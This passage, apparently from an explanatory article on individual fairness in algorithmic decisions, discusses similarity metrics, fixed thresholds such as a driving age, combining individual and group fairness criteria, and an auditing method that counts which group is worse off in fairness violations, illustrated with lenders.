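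Fixed limits such as a driving age are easy to apply, everyone knows them in advance, and they leave officials little room for favouritism. A similarity metric leaves out these benefits. A defender of individual fairness can say that a driving age is slightly unfair to people just below it, but that the benefits justify the unfairness. Anyone who thinks the driving age is completely fair has to conclude that similar treatment is not always necessary for fairness. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* adds that when courts follow precedent, they deliberately treat unlike cases as alike to serve other goals.

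### Using the condition with other tests

Fleisher regarded a clear violation of individual fairness as evidence that a decision is unfair, and compliance as evidence of fairness that other findings can outweigh. He and Binns both recommended using individual and group criteria together as standard practice.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds that applying the same consistency rule to everyone may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others, which can make existing disparities worse. For example, if a minority's members are close together under the metric, a lender can't give the strongest of them a much better chance of approval than the weakest. It has more freedom to reward strong applicants from a group whose members are further apart.

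Ben-David and colleagues propose keeping the evidence about individuals while also measuring how unfairness is distributed between groups. They argue that any violation of individual fairness should be provable from finite evidence. For the Lipschitz condition, two people and their chances of each decision are enough. But the condition shows only that two people's treatment differs too much. Ben-David and colleagues also want to know which person was treated worse, which requires ranking the possible decisions from worse to better.

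An auditor could then count how often each group was worse off in the violations. Suppose two lenders each have 100 violations, all involving one minority and one majority applicant. If the minority applicant is worse off in 50 of the first lender's violations and 90 of the second's, the second lender's unfairness falls mainly on the minority. The auditor's list would still identify the people in each pair, so an applicant who was worse off could use it to challenge the decision.
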